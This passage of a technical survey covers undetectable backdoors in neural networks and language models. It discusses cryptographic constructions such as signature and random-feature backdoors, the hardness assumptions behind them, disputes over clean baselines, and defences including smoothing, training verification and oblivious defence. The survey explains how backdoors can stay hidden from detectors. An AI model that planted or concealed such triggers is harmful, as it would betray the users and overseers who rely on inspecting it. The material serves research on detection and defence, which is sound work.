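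Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability and define it by comparing two adversaries. Both have the backdoored model, but the first can also ask the attacker to trigger any polynomial number of inputs. Each then tries to produce two inputs that are close together but receive different answers. The first adversary may not use any triggered input from the attacker in its answer, since it could otherwise succeed by pairing that input with an ordinary one close by. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient adversary of the first kind, there is an efficient one of the second kind that is at least as likely to succeed, apart from a negligible difference.

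The definition has to be comparative because most classifiers have natural adversarial examples, which an adversary could find without any help. But a comparative definition also counts a backdoor as non-replicable if the weights reveal its key to everyone, because seeing triggered examples then gives an adversary no further help. The condition is most meaningful when Train produces classifiers with no natural adversarial examples. With a non-replicable backdoor, every input would then have an adversarial example that only the key holder could find.

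For ordinary classifiers, the key may give its holder no advantage over outsiders. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that Goldwasser and colleagues didn't analyse whether outsiders could find adversarial examples as strong as the planted ones. In one of their white-box constructions, outsiders can efficiently find stronger ones.

An attacker who only poisons data probably can't get a network to learn a signature check. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers the case where a model learns the rule separating triggered inputs from ordinary ones only through the labels of its training examples. If training on $m$ labelled examples teaches the model this rule, anyone else with $m$ such examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers equally well. A rule that is too hard to learn from examples can't get into the model this way.

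Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. When the rule was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. Both measures stayed at chance for the other rule, which was as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem. The result doesn't help with detection, because the defender must already have labelled examples of triggered inputs. It explains why someone who controls the weights has to build the signature check into the network.

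### Finite models and the choice of baseline

This definition of undetectability describes what happens as $n$ grows and gives no figure for a particular model. The version with 16 groups of pixels is built the same way as the one with 128, but a user who tried 65,536 random images should expect about one to activate the backdoor. The attacker can't always raise $n$ freely, because more groups mean more altered pixels and a digit image has only 784.

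Choudhary and colleagues use a looser standard than negligible advantage. They call an attack undetectable if every efficient distinguisher's advantage tends to zero, however slowly. An advantage of $1/\log_2 n$ meets this standard, but at $n = 4{,}096$ it is about 0.08. A user with a few hundred models from the same supplier could detect a difference of that size if they knew how often the distinguisher flags honest models.

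The distinguisher in the game never receives a triggered input, so the definition doesn't cover cases where the attacker has used the backdoor and someone has kept a triggered input. Ngo and colleagues note the same limit for their signature backdoor. An investigator with one signed image could change a single bit of the signature, and the model's answer would switch back. Few classifiers without a backdoor would change their answer because of an invisible change in one colour value.

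The guarantee also depends on the choice of Train, the clean baseline. In an extreme case, Train could be the Backdoor algorithm with one extra step that deletes the key. Its models would be backdoored too, so they would be perfectly indistinguishable from Backdoor's models. The backdoor would then meet the definition without being hidden in any useful sense. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by considering "natural" training algorithms, but they don't formally define "natural".

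The right baseline isn't obvious for a network that is already trained. Choudhary and colleagues take an honest network and add random noise to some of its weights. They prove, under certain assumptions, that each noisy network gives the same label as the original on every input, and they argue that any sound detector must therefore accept the noisy networks as clean. Eggen and colleagues object that weights with this noise are no longer the product of ordinary training.

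Choudhary and colleagues' argument is sound for a detector that should reject a model only if its behaviour includes a backdoor. But a cautious user can apply a stricter rule and reject any model whose weights don't look like the output of the agreed training method. The user would reject some harmless noisy networks, but might also reject the backdoored ones. A proof that compares backdoored networks only with noisy ones doesn't exclude this possibility.

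## What has been proved about undetectable backdoors, and what users can still do

The signature backdoor is hidden only from users who can't read the weights. But for two simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with access to every weight and all the training data. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, and they compare the backdoored network with one produced by a particular training method. Later papers try to extend the result to networks that people use in practice.

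### Networks with a random hidden layer

Both kinds of network have a single hidden layer. The trainer fills it with random numbers, and training never changes them. In the version called random Fourier features, the network computes

$$h(x) = \text{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big),$$

where the $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random and training sets only the $w_i$. The other version replaces the cosine with ReLU neurons, which output zero when their total input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Training in that version only tunes a threshold, which decides the label from the neurons' outputs.

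The clean network used for comparison is trained by the same method with truly random numbers. The dishonest trainer also runs the method correctly on the user's data, but uses numbers that contain a secret pattern. In the Fourier version, anyone with the key can reverse the network's answer on any input that isn't extremely close to the boundary between the two labels.

The proof is by contradiction. If a detector could tell backdoored networks from clean ones, someone with a batch of numbers of unknown origin could train a network with them and run the detector on it to find out whether the numbers were genuine. Detecting the backdoor is therefore at least as hard as recognising the fake random numbers. In the Fourier version, this argument holds for any training data and any efficient method of training the output weights, including methods designed to resist adversarial examples.

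### The two hardness assumptions

For the Fourier version, recognising the fake numbers is as hard as certain problems about lattices. A lattice in $n$ dimensions is described by $n$ vectors that generate all its grid points. These vectors may be long even if some grid points are close together, and in high dimensions it is hard to find out how close. Goldwasser and colleagues use two approximate versions of this problem. The first is to decide whether the shortest vector between grid points is shorter than a given length or at least $\alpha$ times that length, where $\alpha$ grows polynomially with $n$. The second is to find $n$ independent vectors that are all within a factor $\alpha$ of the shortest possible. They assume that no polynomial-time quantum algorithm solves both. Bruna and co-workers had already proved that anyone who could recognise the fake numbers could solve these problems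 for every lattice.

The ReLU version relies on sparse PCA. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most. The sparse PCA problem is to tell whether data are pure noise or noise that varies slightly more along one hidden direction, which involves only a few of the coordinates.

*BBP Phase Transition for a Doubly Sparse Deformed Model* (2026) describes how the hardness of sparse PCA follows from that of another problem, planted clique. In planted clique, each pair among $n$ people knows each other with probability one half, and the task is to tell whether someone has secretly picked $k$ of them and introduced them all to one another. Among a million people, the largest group of mutual acquaintances that arises by chance has about $2\log_2 n$ members, or 40, so anyone who could check every possible group would notice a planted group of 100. But according to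 *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026), decades of work have produced no polynomial-time method for groups much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$, which is 1,000 here. Researchers have also proved that several broad families of algorithms fail on groups this small.

The planted-clique assumption gives a weaker guarantee in two ways. First, searching for a suspicious group of about $2\log_2 n$ people takes roughly $n^{2\log_2 n}$ steps, which grows faster than any polynomial but far slower than $2^n$. Second, Eggen and colleagues point out that in the ReLU version a distinguisher's advantage tends to zero but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

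### Recent attacks on lattice problems

In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some problems on structured lattices, which have extra algebraic symmetry that makes cryptographic systems more efficient. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, explains that the algorithm gains its speed from this symmetry and that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices.

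Goldwasser and colleagues' assumption concerns arbitrary lattices, so an algorithm that works only on structured ones does not contradict it. The algorithm also takes more than polynomial time, about $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps in the simplest case. CIRG adds that other results in the same release strengthen the theory behind cryptography on unstructured lattices.

Another claim would directly contradict the assumption. *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026) presented a method that would approximate shortest vectors in any lattice. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry responded with a theorem that appears to rule out his approach, and said they knew of no meaningful way around it. Simon revised his paper in October, but the three have not withdrawn their theorem. For now the assumption stands. If a quantum algorithm did break it, the proof would rest on a false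 assumption, but users with ordinary computers would still have no detector.

### Whether the key gives its holder any advantage

An undetectable backdoor isn't necessarily useful to its owner. Bogdanov and colleagues measure its value with backdoor strength, which compares what the owner can do with the key to the best an efficient outsider can do without it. The key is useful only if the strength is above 1. In the Fourier construction it is below 1, because outsiders can find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

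This objection does not refute the proof of undetectability. Together, the two results imply that honestly trained networks of this kind are just as easy to fool. If the outsider's method worked on backdoored networks but usually failed on honestly trained ones, users could detect the backdoor by running it. The user's main problem is therefore the type of network, which is vulnerable no matter who trains it.

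The objection also limits a broader conclusion that Goldwasser and colleagues draw. If a training method that guaranteed robust classifiers had an undetectable backdoor, no efficient test could certify that a delivered classifier was robust, because a backdoored one would pass equally often. The reasoning is valid, but training with random Fourier features does not guarantee a robust classifier.

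Later constructions cover other networks. They differ in their assumptions and in which honest models they use for comparison:

| Construction | Networks | Clean baseline | Assumption behind undetectability | Proved limit on a distinguisher's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier | One random hidden layer | Same training, genuine randomness | Lattice problems are hard | Negligible |
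| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU | One random hidden layer | Same training, genuine randomness | Sparse PCA is hard | Tends to zero |
| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* | Neural networks and language models | Honest models containing obfuscated circuits | Secure obfuscation exists | Negligible |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer | Same training, genuine randomness | None | About $\sqrt{m/n}$, even with unlimited computing |
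| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | Noisy copies of the original | Sparse PCA is hard | Tends to zero |
| Eggen and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | Ordinary trained networks | Conjecture about the detection problem itself | None |

### Different inputs with nearly equal outputs

Unlike a normal trigger, the key in Bogdanov and colleagues' own backdoor changes the input substantially but leaves the output almost the same. This could cause a system that compares images by their embeddings, the lists of numbers a network produces to summarise their content, to treat two different images as a match.

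The networks can have many layers, but they must meet three conditions. The first layer is a random matrix that compresses $n$ input values into $m$ numbers, and training never changes it. The later layers can't stretch or shrink differences between their inputs too much. The network's inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values.

For these networks, Bogdanov and colleagues bound the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models. This distance is the largest advantage that any distinguisher can have, however much computing power it uses. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it is at most of the order of $\sqrt{m/n}$. The proof of this bound needs no hardness assumption. They need one only to show that outsiders can't match the key, and they use lattice problems for this. The strength is

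$$\frac{\text{smallest output difference an efficient outsider can find}}{\text{largest output difference between an input and its triggered version}},$$

where the outsider may pick any two different inputs. It grows roughly as $2^{n/m}$, reduced by a factor that depends on how much the later layers distort distances.

The tests used single-layer networks that compressed 100 inputs to 10, 20 or 30 numbers. The best of three search algorithms found output differences between 0.03 and 0.13, while the key gave differences of about $10^{-10}$. The key's advantage is large, but it was measured against only those three algorithms. The key was also so strong that the bound on total variation distance no longer applies.

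The bound is weak for small networks. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that a simple test has an advantage of the order of $\sqrt{m/n}$, which is not negligible. The test adds up the squares of the first-layer weights, and the total tends to be slightly lower in backdoored networks. They also built a demonstration for small pictures of clothing, in which the first layer compresses 784 inputs to 256 numbers. At that size, the total would be about 200,700 in an honest network and about 256 lower in a backdoored one, with a standard deviation of about 630. If the totals are treated as normally distributed, the test has an advantage of about 0.16. A user who received 100 such networks, either all honest or all backdoored, could combine the results and be right about 98% of the time. The first layer would have to compress its input about 800-fold to bring the test's advantage on one network below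 0.01.

### Honest models that must be obfuscated

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, by Kalavasis and co-workers, covers a much wider range of networks. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two equally long programs with identical behaviour was rewritten. If a backdoor is already undetectable from a network's inputs and outputs, this rewriting can also hide it from someone who inspects the network's internals.

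Bogdanov and colleagues note that the honest models in this comparison must also contain obfuscated circuits. Ordinary training doesn't produce these, so a user who expects an ordinary network could reject every obfuscated one. The theorem is more relevant where suppliers have a legitimate reason to obfuscate their models, such as protecting trade secrets. Obfuscation is still far too inefficient for practical use.

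### The dispute over pre-trained classifiers

A proof of undetectability needs an exact mathematical description of how weights vary between honest training runs. Nobody has such a description for the networks most users download, whose weights all come from training.

Choudhary and colleagues avoid this problem by using noisy copies of one trained image classifier as the baseline, since the distribution of the added noise is known. Their backdoored network differs from these copies only by a faint pattern, and detecting that pattern is at least as hard as sparse PCA. The guarantee applies to multilayer networks, including the convolutional networks and vision transformers used in practice.

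The argument for this baseline is that a sound detector must accept the noisy copies, because they behave exactly like the original classifier. The proof that they do requires the original's decisions to have a large enough margin. A detector that accepts all the noisy copies can then reject hardly any of the backdoored networks.

This argument matters in practice because honest people also change weights after training, for example by rounding them to save memory. A public repository that rejected every such model would reject much of what its users want. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training would not produce the noisy copies. Their objection matters more to a user who has agreed on a training method with a supplier and can insist on a model that the method would normally produce.

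The experiments also suggest that the theorem doesn't fully describe networks of the size tested. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was above 93%, but accuracy was 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points below the clean baseline. If the noise caused this loss, the noisy copies don't behave exactly like the original. If the copies do behave exactly like the original, they are just as accurate, and someone who knew that accuracy could recognise a network that was 8 points worse by testing it on about 1,000 images. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12, but none was looking for a drop in accuracy.

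Eggen and colleagues use a more natural baseline, ordinary trained networks, but don't prove that their backdoor is undetectable. The backdoor strengthens a direction that already separates two classes inside the trained network. They show that detecting it amounts to deciding which of two unknown distributions the weights came from, and conjecture that this is intractable in practice. They also assume that the user has no clean models to compare with. Goldwasser and colleagues' definition is stricter, because whoever designs the distinguisher knows the honest training method and can run it. Five existing defences, including pruning and Neural Cleanse, failed to remove Eggen and colleagues' backdoor without making the network unusable.

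### Adding noise to the inputs

A user may be able to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse smoothing, in which the user runs the model on many noisy versions of an input and averages the outputs. They consider models that output a number between −1 and 1. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, the smoothed model $\tilde{h}$ satisfies

$$|\tilde{h}(x)-\tilde{h}(y)| \le \frac{e\sqrt{2}}{\sigma}\,\|x-y\|,$$

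so two inputs that are close together always get similar outputs. This holds for any model, including one that an attacker designed.

Smoothing can make the model less accurate. If the correct answer changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and the inputs are spread evenly over some region, the average error rises by at most $2L\sigma\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. Users can't easily check these conditions, but the protection doesn't depend on them, so users can safely measure the smoothed model's accuracy on their own data.

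The guarantee is hard to use on images. Changing a single pixel from 0 to 1 moves an image by a distance of 1. To guarantee that this changes the output by no more than 0.5, $\sigma$ must be about 7.7. Noise of that size on pixels between 0 and 1 would hide the image. Less noise may work in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Averaging is also slow, since estimating the smoothed output to within 0.1 with 99% confidence takes about 1,060 runs of the model under the bound that Goldwasser and colleagues use.

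An attacker who knows $\sigma$ can plan for it by using a larger trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes, which let a message be recovered after some damage, could make their signature backdoor resistant to moderate noise. Smoothing also does nothing against Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor. The key leaves the output almost unchanged for every noisy version of an input, so the averages remain almost equal.

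### Verifying the training

A trainer can use a cryptographic proof to show that they ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data, without the user repeating the work. In Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box constructions, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but tampers with the random numbers, so the proof has to cover those too. The user could supply the random numbers, the trainer could prove that they were drawn properly, or several servers could generate them together, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest.

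Part of this is easy for networks with a random layer that training never changes. The user can generate that layer, which is the part the trainer would have tampered with, and check that it comes back unaltered. A proof of the whole training run would also expose later edits to the weights, like those in the two attacks on trained image classifiers.

Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and the proof helps only users who know which algorithm they want. A company that hires a supplier for its expertise usually leaves the method to the supplier, and Goldwasser and colleagues regard this case as much harder. A correct training run also doesn't protect against poisoned examples already in the data.

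### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is to train the network further on clean data. Choudhary and colleagues found that this weakened their backdoor much more in some networks than in others. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that any network can be rewritten, at a similar size and with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but further gradient descent never changes it. A user would probably become suspicious of a network that never learned anything. It is an open question whether Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box backdoors can be made to survive further training.

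*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) proves that, for some tasks, a backdoor can be removed even if it is undetectable. The methods need only queries to the model, and rely on a pattern in the correct answers that the attacker can't change.

The idea is easiest to see when the correct answer $f(x)$ is a linear function with no constant term. For any $r$,

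$$f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r).$$

To get an answer for a suspicious input $x$, the user chooses a random $r$, runs the model on $x+r$ and $r$, and subtracts the second output from the first. The attacker may have designed $x$ but had no control over $r$. If both new inputs look like ordinary random inputs, and the model is wrong on 1% of such inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. Repeating this with many values of $r$ and taking the median makes an error extremely unlikely.

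The paper gives methods of this kind for tasks where the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function. Nobody knows a similar equation for recognising stop signs, where adding two photographs produces nothing meaningful. Another method cleans the whole model at once if a few strong, simple patterns largely determine the correct answers. Users could often train their own models for tasks with such a simple structure, which limits the value of the result for people who outsource training.

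### When defence is possible in principle

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies which kinds of model a user can defend against backdoors. In the paper's game, the attacker changes a model's answer on one input, the trigger, while leaving its answers the same on almost all others. The defender receives a model and an input, and has to decide whether the input is the trigger of a backdoored model. The trigger is drawn at random from the ordinary inputs, so the attacker doesn't choose it.

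If models of this kind are easy to learn from examples, the defender can collect random inputs, label them with the suspect model, train a new model on these labels, and compare the two models' answers on the input in question. If the backdoor affects few enough ordinary inputs, the defender's sample, like a validation set, will probably contain none of them. The new model then learns the original behaviour and will probably disagree with the backdoored model on the trigger.

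When computing power is unlimited, whether the defender can win depends on the models' VC dimension. If that dimension is $d$, the models can label some set of $d$ inputs in every possible way. If only those inputs occur, the attacker can change the label of one, a share $1/d$ of the inputs, and leave a model that looks as legitimate as the original. The defender can therefore win reliably only if the backdoor affects a share much smaller than $1/d$.

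Learning a new model is sometimes harder than defending the old one. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no tests. When inputs are uniformly random, a rule that affects very few of them needs many tests, so the defender can flag any input that goes through unusually many. But Christiano and colleagues also prove, assuming that secure obfuscation exists, that no efficient defence works for all logic circuits of polynomial size, or for all neural networks, since these can imitate such circuits. The result leaves open whether a defence could work for the networks that ordinary training produces.

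The random trigger is a major restriction because real attackers choose triggers that ordinary data almost never contain. In the two-dimensional example, clean points place no limit on the second weight, so they don't determine how a newly trained model treats a triggered point. A new model may well ignore a patch that its training data never contained, but Christiano and colleagues' theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.
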